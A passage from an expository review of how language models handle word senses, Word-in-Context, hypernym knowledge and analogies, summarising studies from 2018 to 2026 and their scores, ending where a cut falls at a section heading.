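For instance, the key labelled "ties" with the Iraqi Oil Ministry as drawn contests. In a sentence from another SemEval data set, from 2010, mangroves provide "nurseries" for fish. The key gave the greenhouse sense, and WordNet has no sense that fits. More than half of the hardest items had labels that the linguist would change, and some of the systems' apparent errors were actually correct answers.

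The corrections raised every system's score without changing the ranking. On the 4,917 items in the corrected version of the main test, BEM rose from 76.2% to 79.5% and ESCHER from 78.3% to 81.6%. The review also produced a higher estimate of human performance. Among items with a suitable sense and the correct word form, the linguist accepted the existing label in 91.1% of cases, and Maru and colleagues proposed this as the new target for systems.

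The 91.1% is not directly comparable with the older 80%. The linguist was reviewing existing labels, and it is easier to accept someone else's reasonable answer than to arrive at it independently. The calculation also leaves out the cases where WordNet's list failed. Counting those as disagreements would lower the figure to 84.7%. Even so, the review undermines the use of 80% as a limit on what a system could achieve.

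### 42D and hardEN

Maru and colleagues created a data set called 42D to test rare senses directly. They took one passage from the British National Corpus for each of 42 subject areas, and a linguist labelled the words. They kept only the 370 items whose correct sense does not occur in SemCor and is not the first in WordNet, so a program that always chooses the first sense scores zero. ESCHER scored 54.1%, BEM scored 47.8%, and a system that uses WordNet-style links instead of labelled sentences scored 28.1%.

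A second linguist labelled 42D without seeing the first one's answers, and the two agreed on 79.6% of the items, 25 points above the best system. The 91.1% figure did not come from two people working independently, so the 79.6% is the clearest evidence in the study that people were still ahead.

The other new test, hardEN, consists of the 476 items that all seven systems missed in 42D, the corrected main test and a corrected version of the 2010 data. The other 5,766 items form softEN. The seven systems score zero on hardEN by design, so comparing a later system's score with theirs does not show how much better it is. Even a worse system can score above zero if it makes different mistakes. When Maru and colleagues trained ESCHER only on automatically written sentences, one for each sense, it scored 33.6% on hardEN, but its score on softEN fell from 86.8% to 64.3%. A gain on hardEN is therefore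 meaningful only if the softEN score does not fall. General language models later did better than these systems on both challenge sets, though GPT-4o answered fewer than half of the hardEN items correctly.

Combining the systems did not solve the problem of rare senses either. A weighted vote among all seven raised the score on softEN to 88.3% but reached only 48.9% on 42D, five points below ESCHER alone. When one system has correctly chosen a rare sense, the others, which share a bias towards common senses, outvote it.

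### Word-in-Context

All of these tests depend on WordNet's list of senses. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) proposed the Word-in-Context test, which appeared at a conference in 2019. In this test, a model only has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| *Justify* the margins | The end *justifies* the means | no |
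| *Air* pollution | Open a window and let in some *air* | yes |
| The expanded *window* will give us time | You have a two-hour *window* | yes |

An earlier test of meaning in context mostly paired different words, and ordinary word2vec embeddings, which ignore the sentence, did better on it than human raters. In Word-in-Context, both sentences contain the same word, so such an embedding gives the word the same vector in both and does no better than chance, which is 50% because the answer is "yes" for half of the pairs.

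The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of English verbs. Two examples listed under the same sense make a "yes" pair, and examples of different senses make a "no" pair. The test set has 1,400 pairs, with at most three per word. WordNet gives "run" more than 40 senses, many of them hard to tell apart, so Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were too close. They dropped a pair if WordNet linked the two senses directly, if the senses shared a parent, or if both belonged to the same one of 44 broad categories, such as shapes or substances.

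The system therefore sees no dictionary, but dictionaries still determine the answers. Four people who were not lexicographers each judged 100 pairs without a list of senses, and their average accuracy was 80%. On a sample of the removed pairs, it was 57%, barely better than guessing, so removing them made the test much clearer. The 80% measures how closely ordinary speakers' idea of "the same meaning" matches the dictionaries'. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados expected that people would do much better if they could see the definitions.

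The first systems did poorly. The larger version of BERT reached 65.5% by comparing the target word's two vectors and answering "yes" if their cosine was above a threshold. A baseline that compared the average embedding of all the words in each sentence reached 58.7%, so BERT's vectors for the target word added about seven points over the general similarity of the sentences. Systems trained specially for the task later reached the mid-to-high 70s, and the best in Navigli's survey scored 77.5%.

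Word-in-Context became widely known as part of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests published in 2019. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, recall that GPT-3 and DeepMind's later model Chinchilla both scored close to chance on it when researchers put the question in a prompt. Those results are now dated, but they raised the question of why models that used words fluently struggled to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

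### Do the two tasks reduce to each other?

In 2022 Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak argued that Word-in-Context and WSD are equivalent. As Zhou and colleagues summarise the argument, a solution to either task gives a solution to the other, provided that differences in meaning correspond to differences between senses. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) uses WSD to solve Word-in-Context. It finds the nearest sense for the word in each sentence and answers "yes" if the two senses are the same. In the other direction, a program that could always tell whether two uses of a word share a meaning could also find the sense of "bank" in a new sentence. It would compare the sentence with an example of each sense and choose the sense whose example matches.

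Zhou and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that the tasks are equivalent as tests of language models. A WSD question lists the senses, which indicates how fine the distinctions should be, while a Word-in-Context question gives no such indication. Their example is "club", in one sentence about joining a tennis club and another about a club that voted to raise its fees. The answer key marks the meanings as the same, but a model may answer "different" because it separates a sporting club from a body that makes decisions. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, who created Word-in-Context, took part in the study.

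The researchers tested six open-weight models, a large and a small one from each of the Llama 3, DeepSeek and Mistral families. None was close to the best models of 2026. They avoided the original Word-in-Context pairs, which the models might have seen in training, and made two new sets:

- The coarse set has 2,798 pairs for 20 nouns with clearly different senses, such as the two meanings of "bank".
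- The fine set has 1,185 pairs for 924 words, built from WordNet's usage examples. One "no" pair is "room for improvement" and "room to pass".

For each set, they varied the prompt in two ways. Some prompts listed the word's candidate senses and others did not. Some asked the model to work step by step, stating the word's meaning in each sentence before answering, and others asked for the answer alone. The mean accuracies of the six models, in percent, were:

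| Prompt | Coarse pairs | Fine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| no senses, answer only | 74.9 | 67.7 |
| no senses, step by step | 78.5 | 66.8 |
| senses listed, answer only | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| senses listed, step by step | 84.9 | 71.4 |

Listing the senses raised the mean in every comparison, by 6.4 points for coarse pairs with step-by-step work and by 4.2 for fine pairs without it. Not every model improved, however. On coarse pairs with step-by-step work, the larger Llama model rose from 85.9% to 95.3%, but the smaller Mistral model fell from 73.0% to 61.5%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of senses gives the model information about the word as well as showing how fine the distinctions should be, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the second effect.

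Step-by-step work helped on coarse pairs but slightly lowered the mean score on fine ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that asking a model to explain its answer leads it to treat small differences between the sentences as differences in meaning. The errors on the coarse pairs fit this explanation. Without senses or step-by-step work, the models answered "different" for 69% of the pairs, although only half were different. They correctly labelled 94% of the pairs with different meanings but only 56% of those with the same meaning. With both senses and step-by-step work, they correctly labelled 74% of the same-meaning pairs.

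### The human review

Human reviewers then examined a sample of the models' errors from step-by-step prompts, 120 on the coarse pairs and 140 on the fine ones. They judged each pair themselves before reading the model's explanation and deciding what had gone wrong.

| Verdict | Coarse pairs | Fine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| the model was right | 39 | 76 |
| it misidentified a meaning | 54 | 19 |
| it identified the meanings but gave the wrong answer | 21 | 33 |
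| other or undecided | 6 | 12 |

On the fine pairs, the reviewers sided with the model against the answer key in 54% of the supposed errors. If the same share held for all the errors in step-by-step answers, the models' average accuracy on these pairs would rise from about 69% to about 86%. This estimate is generous, because nobody checked the pairs on which a model had agreed with a wrong label. The reviewers had also read the model's explanation before judging, which may have persuaded them in doubtful cases.

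The reviewers also recorded where a model's distinctions were too fine or too coarse compared with the human judgment. On coarse pairs they found 32 overly fine distinctions and no overly coarse ones. On fine pairs they found 31 and 14. Many wrong answers therefore came from models that interpreted both sentences correctly but separated uses that people would group together. On the coarse pairs, however, misidentified meanings were the largest category of error.

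### When both tasks use the same list

The researchers also gave the models WSD questions about the same 20 nouns, with the same senses, which allows a fairer comparison of the two tasks. When the models worked step by step, their mean accuracy was 92.7%, almost eight points higher than on the coarse pairs with senses listed. Zhou and colleagues take the gap as a sign that Word-in-Context is harder even when the senses are listed.

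Much of the gap, however, arises because a model that solves a pair by identifying senses normally has to get two sentences right. If it is right 92.7% of the time on each, and its mistakes are independent, it will get both right 0.927² = 86% of the time, close to the 84.9% observed. Five of the six models did at least as well on pairs as this calculation predicts from their own WSD scores. The smaller Mistral model was predicted to score about 80% but scored 61.5%.

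Zhou and colleagues tested the two-step method directly. They had each model choose a sense for each sentence separately, and a program then compared the two choices. The smaller Mistral model's score rose to 82.3%, so it had been able to identify the senses but had failed to compare them. The other small models gained one or two points. Of the large models, Mistral's gained three points, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and Llama's lost almost two.

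These figures support Hauer and Kondrak's reduction when both tasks use the same list of senses. That condition is not met when the model has no list, since two uses of "club" can have the same meaning in one dictionary and different meanings in another. A model may then score low on Word-in-Context because it divides the senses differently or because it misunderstands the sentences, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

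## Asking language models about hypernyms, 2019 to 2026

A language model that completes "A robin is a …" with "bird" has named a hypernym. It may have learned that robins belong to the class of birds, or only that "bird" often follows those words. To find out which, researchers test whether the model draws conclusions that depend on the hierarchy, such as that a robin has the usual properties of birds and that a bird need not be a robin. Most published tests used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so it matters which model each finding comes from.

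### Filling in the blank

BERT learned by predicting words that its developers had hidden in ordinary sentences, so a tester can question it by leaving a blank. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took 18 nouns and nine categories from a 1983 experiment on people's brain responses, and used them in sentences with and without "not":

| Sentence | True completion | False completion |
|---|---|---|
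| A robin is a … | bird | tree |
| A robin is not a … | tree | bird |

In sentences without "not", the right category was among BERT's five most likely words for all 18 nouns. The larger of two versions ranked it first for 44% of the nouns and ranked the noun itself first for the rest, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Ettinger also compared the probabilities of the two completions, and BERT gave the true one a higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones.

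The second result is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks, because BERT predicts what people write, and people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. In the 1983 experiment, people's early brain responses also favoured "bird" after "A robin is not a". Ettinger also tried more natural sentences, such as one about whether smokers find that quitting isn't very easy. The larger BERT preferred the true completion in every negative sentence of this kind, though Ettinger suspected that such statements were more common in its training text. *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (2020) proposes a different test, with a context in which "Robin" could be anything, even the name of a tree. A model would have to work out from the context that this Robin is not a bird.

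BERT's success on the affirmative sentences also depended on whether the noun was singular or plural. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) extended the test to 576 nouns and asked about each in both forms. When its answers were limited to the nine categories, BERT was right on 67.5% of the singular sentences and 44.1% of the plural ones, but on both for only 36.6% of the nouns. It completed "A car is a …" with "vehicle" and "Cars are …" with "trees". An older method, choosing the category with the nearest word2vec embedding, was right in both forms for 43.8% of the nouns.

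BERT did better, at 78%, on pairs that occur in Wikipedia in the form "X is a Y". Ravichander and colleagues suggested that BERT might be retrieving phrases it had seen in training. This is plausible, but these pairs may also be easier for other reasons, such as being more typical.

A plural sentence may also just be a poor question, since the word after "Robins are" is often an adjective. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tested how much the wording matters, using 863 nouns with 25 hypernyms between them. These are some of the wordings, with the share of nouns for which BERT's first answer matched the key:

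| Wording | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| An apple is a type of … | 16.2 |
| An apple is a … | 30.3 |
| My favorite … is an apple | 35.7 |
| a …, such as an apple | 48.3 |
| An apple is a …. So is a pear. | 51.7 |

The most explicit wording scored lowest, while Hearst's "such as" wording scored well. The best score rose to 57.4% when Hanna and Mareček ignored answers that repeated the noun. They also checked 100 answers to the "such as" wording that had been marked wrong and found that 35 were correct, including "felony" for "embezzlement".

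But a wording that produces more right answers may not specifically elicit hypernyms. For 438 of the 1,500 test terms in the 2018 hypernym discovery contest, BERT's 15 most likely completions of the "such as" wording included "few", presumably because people write phrases like "a few, such as Minneapolis". Hanna and Mareček concluded that their method could not distinguish understanding of the relation from memorised examples.

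Ravichander and colleagues looked for the relation in BERT's vectors instead of its answers. They trained a classifier to recognise hypernym pairs from the two words' contextual vectors. It scored 92.8% when the test hypernyms had appeared in the training pairs and 58.5% when they had not, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that received only the hypernym did no better than chance, so the result was not due to the lexical memorisation that misled earlier classifiers. The classifier seems to have learned which words belong under each familiar hypernym, but not a general relation it could apply to new ones.

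BERT's vectors still contain information about the hierarchy. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček trained a program to predict a word's depth in WordNet, and the distance between two words, from about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors. This does not show that BERT uses the information when it fills in a blank.

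### What a wug inherits

A hierarchy is useful because facts about a kind usually apply to its members. Someone who hears that a wug is a robin can conclude that a wug can fly, without ever having seen one. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested whether 22 models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, draw this kind of conclusion. They compared pairs such as:

- A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly.
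- A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly.

A model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability in the first text than in the second. It cannot have memorised that wugs fly, but it could still succeed by associating "robin" with "fly". Misra and colleagues therefore added a second invented kind. After "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin", the model should give "can fly" a higher probability for a wug than for a dax. Both animals now appear in both versions, so the association alone is no help. The average accuracies were:

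| Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| real animals, such as robin and penguin | 67.1 |
| one invented kind | 68.9 |
| two invented kinds, the right one introduced last | 59.2 |
| two invented kinds, the wrong one introduced last | 47.2 |

Chance is 50% throughout. GPT-J scored as much as 26 points below chance when the wrong kind came last, so it usually assigned the property to the last kind mentioned. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance in a smaller version of this test.

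Some of the correct answers with one invented kind did not come from inheritance either. If a model gives "can fly" a higher probability for penguins than for robins, inheritance would lead it to make the same mistake about a wug that is a penguin. But when the models were wrong about the real animals, they were still right about the invented kind 41% of the time.

The models that failed these tests date from 2022 or earlier and received no solved examples, and Misra and colleagues did not test people on the same items. Newer models did better at related tasks. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers reasoning from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds can fly", which has penguins as an exception. Models with overall accuracy above 90% stayed stable on arguments with more than three premises, and most of them also handled negation well. The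 main exception was GPT-4o, which fell to chance or below on three of the argument patterns without solved examples.

### Judging direction by memory and frequency

A model that has learned a hierarchy should accept an inference from the narrower term to the broader one and reject the reverse. McKenna, Li and colleagues tested this with verbs, which also form hierarchies, in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They used pairs of sentences with the same two nouns or names but different verb phrases. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not vice versa. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, giving each model four solved examples in the prompt.

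McKenna and colleagues suspected that the models' answers depended on the conclusion alone. They first asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, and then replaced the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The three models wrongly accepted such inferences 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as often when they had labelled the conclusion true.

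Names also affected the results, although they don't affect whether an inference is valid. "Exports tons of rice" implies "exports rice" whichever country is the exporter. When McKenna and colleagues swapped the names for other common ones, GPT-3.5's recall of valid inferences fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. With rare names it fell only to 66.5%, so familiarity with a name seems to have made new inferences about it harder.

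The second shortcut was word frequency. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "location X", which left the models with little to remember, and again used random premises. The models wrongly accepted a conclusion 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when its verb phrase was more common than the one in the premise. To measure how much the shortcuts affected scores on the original task, the researchers separated items on which a shortcut gives the right answer from items on which it gives the wrong one. On the scale below, 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

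| Model | Memory right | Memory wrong | Frequency right | Frequency wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Memory had a much larger effect than frequency. The average gap for frequency widened from 10 points with the original names to 16 points when labels replaced them. McKenna and colleagues also found the same kinds of error in GPT-4, but these results do not cover the leading models of 2026.

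Frequency is a tempting shortcut because broader words tend to be more common. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared verb pairs in WordNet, such as "whisper" and "talk", and found that the broader verbs were on average about three times as frequent as the narrower ones. Suppose a program follows only one rule, which is to accept an inference if the word in the conclusion is more common than the word in the premise. For sentences about something in the garden, it would answer as follows:

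| Premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a poodle | a dog | yes | yes |
| a dog | a poodle | no | no |
| a dog | a canine | yes | no |
| a canine | a dog | no | yes |
| no dog | no poodle | yes | no |
| no poodle | no dog | no | yes |

The rule gives the right answer for "poodle" and "dog" in either order, so a test that only swaps the words in ordinary pairs will not show that a model is using it. The rule fails when the narrower word is more common, as with "dog" and "canine", and when negation reverses the direction of entailment.

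By contrast, a model that relies on memory does fail when someone swaps an ordinary pair. If it accepts familiar truths, it will correctly accept the inference from "Lassie is a dog" to "Lassie is an animal". It will also accept the reverse inference, because "Lassie is a dog" is true, even though it does not follow from "Lassie is an animal".

Cheng and colleagues tested newer models on the same kind of verb pairs, before and after training them on a set of inference examples. The scores here are areas under a curve, which summarise how well a model separates valid from invalid inferences at every possible threshold:

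| Model | Frequency right, before | Frequency right, after | Frequency wrong, before | Frequency wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Training raised the three smaller models' scores by 7 to 18 points on items where frequency gives the right answer, but changed their scores on the other items by less than 3 points. A higher overall score after such training is therefore poor evidence of better inference. The two groups of items may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but that would not explain why nearly all the improvement was in one group. Cheng and colleagues tested no model larger than Llama 3 70B, released in 2024.

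*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this kind of error more generally. A model may follow an association that is frequent in its training text even when the prompt supports a less frequent one.

Most evidence about negation in models after BERT comes from tests that are not about hypernyms. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises several. In 2023 Thinh Hung Truong and colleagues found that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to negation, and that larger models were no better or even worse unless they had been trained to follow instructions. On a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences from the same year, models also relied on superficial cues, and further training reduced this but did not eliminate it. In a 2026 study of ethical decisions, open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the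 time when the prompt contained a simple negation. None of these results shows how the strongest models would handle "no dog" and "no poodle".

### Naming a hypernym and accepting one

A model's answers may also conflict depending on whether a tester asks for a hypernym or proposes one. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found such conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model gave "fruit" the highest probability as the completion of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It accepted that poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of".

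Only the olive example is clearly a contradiction. Most people would also agree that a poodle is a mammal but answer "dog" if asked what it is. All possible completions share a fixed total probability, so a high probability for "dog" leaves less for "mammal", while a yes-or-no question tests one word at a time.

Rodriguez and colleagues measured the disagreement over many pairs, half of them correct. For each pair they calculated two scores:

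- for completing the sentence, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the hypernym as the next word
- for judging the pair, log(P(yes) / P(no))

The two scores had a correlation of 0.76 over all pairs, partly because both methods separated correct hypernyms from incorrect ones. Among the correct pairs alone, the correlation was 0.55.

They then trained the model to make the two rankings agree, either by changing its judgments to match its completions or the reverse. In the results below, the judging score is the percentage chance that a correct pair gets a higher score than a wrong one, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the right hypernyms came among the completions:

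| Training | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, correct pairs | Judging score | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.76 | 0.55 | 97.0 | 19.4 |
| judgments follow completions | 0.94 | 0.88 | 93.5 | 22.1 |
| completions follow judgments | 0.87 | 0.73 | 95.6 | 43.1 |

The first kind of training produced the most agreement but made the judgments slightly less accurate. This may be because the judgments were trained to follow the completions, which favour the most natural answer over others that are equally true. The second kind more than doubled the MRR, which suggests that the model could recognise many hypernyms that it seldom produced. Rodriguez and colleagues tested only models with two or three billion parameters, so the size of the disagreement in much larger models is unknown.

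### From dog to animal, in text and pictures

The relation is transitive, so a model that finds a dog in a scene should also find a canine, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal there. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested this with TaxonomiGQA, which they introduced in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They turned labelled images into written descriptions, asked yes-or-no questions about them, and replaced one word of each question with each of its hypernyms. Every question also had four variants with an unrelated word, to catch models that always answer "yes". A model got credit only if it answered the question and all four variants correctly.

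The strictest measure, hierarchical consistency, requires a model to be right at every level of a chain. If a model is right 90% of the time at each of five levels, and its errors are independent, it will get only about 59% of chains (0.9⁵) entirely right. Even a perfect score would not prove that the model reasons from one level to the next, because it could have learned separately that dogs are mammals and that dogs are animals.

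Qin and colleagues compared seven language models with versions that had received further training on images. Although the test contained only text, the image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal or a vehicle, both models in most pairs did similarly well. The two models in each pair also arranged concepts internally in nearly the same way. Qin and colleagues concluded that training on images had improved how the models apply their knowledge of the hierarchy but left the knowledge itself largely unchanged. A model can therefore answer direct questions about hypernyms well and still have room to improve at using the same facts in a longer text. Most of the models had seven or eight billion parameters, and none was among the strongest of 2026.

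Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, examined whether a model can apply a hypernym learned from text to pictures. They used two small versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. On written questions about whether one thing is a type of another, the two versions had F1 scores of 78.5 and 88.5, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers. Always giving the more common answer scored 46.7.

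Xu and colleagues then connected each model to an image program that had never processed text. They trained only the connection between the two, using questions about specific things such as sparrows and koalas. In the strictest version, no training question contained a hypernym. The combined system still did better than chance at recognizing that a new picture of a sparrow showed a bird, so its knowledge that sparrows are birds must have come from what the language model had learned from text.

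One explanation is that the system identifies a cardinal and then applies a rule that cardinals are birds. To test this, the researchers trained it with deliberately wrong labels. The system still recognised birds when they paired "cardinal" with pictures of eagles and "parrot" with pictures of pheasants. But it did no better than chance when they paired "cardinal" with pictures of hummus and "parrot" with pictures of bandages, although the rule would have given the expected answer there too. The language model's link between "cardinal" and "bird" was enough only when the pictures within a category also looked alike.

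## Analogy questions put to large language models, 2020 to 2026

The vector offset method answers every analogy with the same calculation, so its score depends on where the embeddings lie. A large language model can take the question as a sentence, such as "Man is to king as woman is to", and predict the next word. It may calculate something like an offset along the way, repeat an analogy that appeared many times in its training text, or pick a word that often occurs near "king" and "woman". Because all three can produce "queen", the answer is evidence of what the model can do but no longer tests the geometry of its vectors.

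### GPT-3 and the SAT questions

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on the 374 SAT questions that Turney had used. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 answered 53.7% correctly without solved examples and 65.2% with some in the prompt. Turney's program, which counted phrases on web pages, had answered 56% correctly, and the estimated average for college applicants was 57%.

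Ushio and colleagues tested three smaller models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and GPT-2. In one question, the task is to choose the pair related in the same way as "word" and "language" from paint : portrait, poetry : rhythm, note : music, tale : story and week : year. The researchers turned each choice into a sentence, such as "word is to language as note is to music", and took the one the model rated most probable as its answer.

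A sentence can also be probable just because its last word is likely in any case. To correct for this, one can score each choice as

log P(second word | question pair, first word) − α × log P(second word | question pair),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model gives "story" a probability of 0.5 after "tale" and 0.4 whatever the first word is, and gives "music" 0.4 after "note" and 0.1 whatever the first word is. With α at 0, "story" wins. With α at 1, the scores are log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 for "story" and log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for "music", which is the right answer. The scoring method that usually worked best made a correction of this kind for both words of the choice.

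The accuracies on all 374 questions, in percent, show how much such settings matter:

| System | Plain sentence probability | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 32.6 | 42.8 |
| GPT-2 | 41.4 | 57.8 |
| RoBERTa | 49.6 | 55.8 |

Offsets between GloVe embeddings, an older method, scored 48.9% on the same questions, higher than two of the three models before the scoring was adjusted. The scores in the last column are too high because the researchers used the test answers to choose the settings. But when they chose the settings using 37 questions and tested on the other 337, GPT-2 still scored 56.7%. The best settings varied between sets of questions, so a single low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

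Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They added each question and the model's choice to the prompt for the next one. GPT-3 scored above the estimated average for applicants on the SAT questions. They also used three sets that psychologists had already given to people, with two-choice questions such as drive : car :: burn : ?, where the choices are "wood" and "fire". Guessing gives 50% on these sets, compared with 20% on the SAT questions. GPT-3 did at least as well as people on two of the sets and slightly worse on the third, where both GPT-3 and people did worse when the two pairs were far apart in meaning.

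### The dispute over altered problems

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained for it. Much of their evidence did not involve word meaning. In letter-string problems, the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". In digit matrices, the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers. In another kind of problem, the solver chooses which of two stories has the same pattern of causes as a third.

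Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that these methods could not establish such an ability. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the new order in the prompt, and found that GPT-3 did much worse than people on most kinds of letter-string problem. They reasoned that if the model had learned the abstract rule, it should have been able to apply it to an unfamiliar order.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this test to 28 altered alphabets and several made of symbols, and gave the same problems to people. On the simplest letter strings, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well whichever alphabet they had, while the models' scores fell. On harder problems, people and models both did poorly. Lewis and Mitchell also altered the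 other two kinds of problem, with these accuracies in percent:

| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| digit matrix, last cell empty | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| digit matrix, any cell empty | 77.1 | 47.7 |
| digit matrix, symbols for digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| stories, right answer listed first | 78 | 100 |
| stories, right answer listed second | 78 | 72 |

Moving the empty cell lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, even though the rule stayed the same. Replacing the digits with symbols had almost no effect on its score, so unfamiliar material was not always an obstacle. The story results are less certain because there were only 18 stories.

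Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models' errors came from difficulty with counting. They argued that using a shuffled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in the list, and that language models are known to count badly. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used programs to look up the letters' positions, and then did about as well as people. It did equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that they had made up for the purpose, so it is unlikely to have relied on memorised answers.

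Lewis and Mitchell answered that one doesn't need to know that "b" is the sixth letter to see which letter comes after it. In their checks, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, even in reordered alphabets, which is evidence against an explanation based on counting alone. But the ability to run programs did raise the scores, so keeping track of positions was probably part of the difficulty. Neither side tested models trained to reason at length before answering, which were common by 2026.

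Very little of this bears on word analogies. Only the story problems use ordinary language, and they test the order of causes, not the relation between two words. Lewis and Mitchell left out four-term word analogies because they thought language models solve them easily, probably thanks to the embeddings. Webb and colleagues' results suggest that a model can do well on one kind of problem and poorly on the other. A version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code did well on the digits and letter strings but close to chance on word analogies. The original GPT-3 did comparatively well on the word analogies.

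### What people and models answer when there are no choices

Multiple-choice scores say little about the answers that people would come up with themselves. In 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths gave people 846 unfinished analogies without any choices and collected 26,265 answers. They then compared three rules for predicting an answer to A : B :: C : ? from word embeddings:

- The parallelogram rule looks for words near B − A + C.
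- The similarity rule looks for words near C and ignores A and B, like one of Linzen's baselines.
- The nearest-neighbour rule looks near C if A is closer to B than to C, and otherwise looks near B.

The parallelogram predicted people's favourite answers fairly well, but the two simpler rules fit the full set of answers better. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the parallelogram may be a poor model of how people complete analogies.

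In their 2026 study of the parallelogram theory, Liu, Griffiths and colleagues considered another explanation. People might recognise a good analogy but often fail to think of one, in which case their answers would be a poor test of the theory. To check this possibility, the researchers gave the same 846 questions to six language models, asking each question ten times in each of four wordings, which produced 203,040 answers.

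They also recruited 390 American adults to rate the answers to 588 of the questions. The raters saw complete analogies and judged, from 1 to 7, how similar the second relation was to the first. They did not see answers that only one person or one model had given. In the table, a positive number means that the raters preferred the model's answers to people's:

| Model | All answers | Commonest answers only |
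|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.18 | no significant difference |
| o4-mini | 0.17 | no significant difference |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.13 | no significant difference |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01, not significant | −0.10 |

Five of the six models scored higher than people on average, though by less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. The lead disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common human answer with each model's most common answer. These answers made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'. The other human answers included many weak ones, which lowered the human average. Part of this contrast between people and models is artificial, because the settings for the four open-weight models stopped them from giving their least probable answers.

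Models sometimes found a better word than anyone in the human sample. For enigma : puzzlement :: explosion : ?, they gave "shock", which raters scored at 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. In all, 217 answers given only by models scored higher than every human answer to the same question.

The ratings measure quality imperfectly because some questions have more than one reasonable reading. In diary : person :: biography : ?, the person may be the diary's author or its subject, so the answer could be "author" or "subject". People mostly said "author" and the models "subject". Liu and colleagues think raters tend to favour whichever reading comes to mind first.

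### Good answers and the parallelogram

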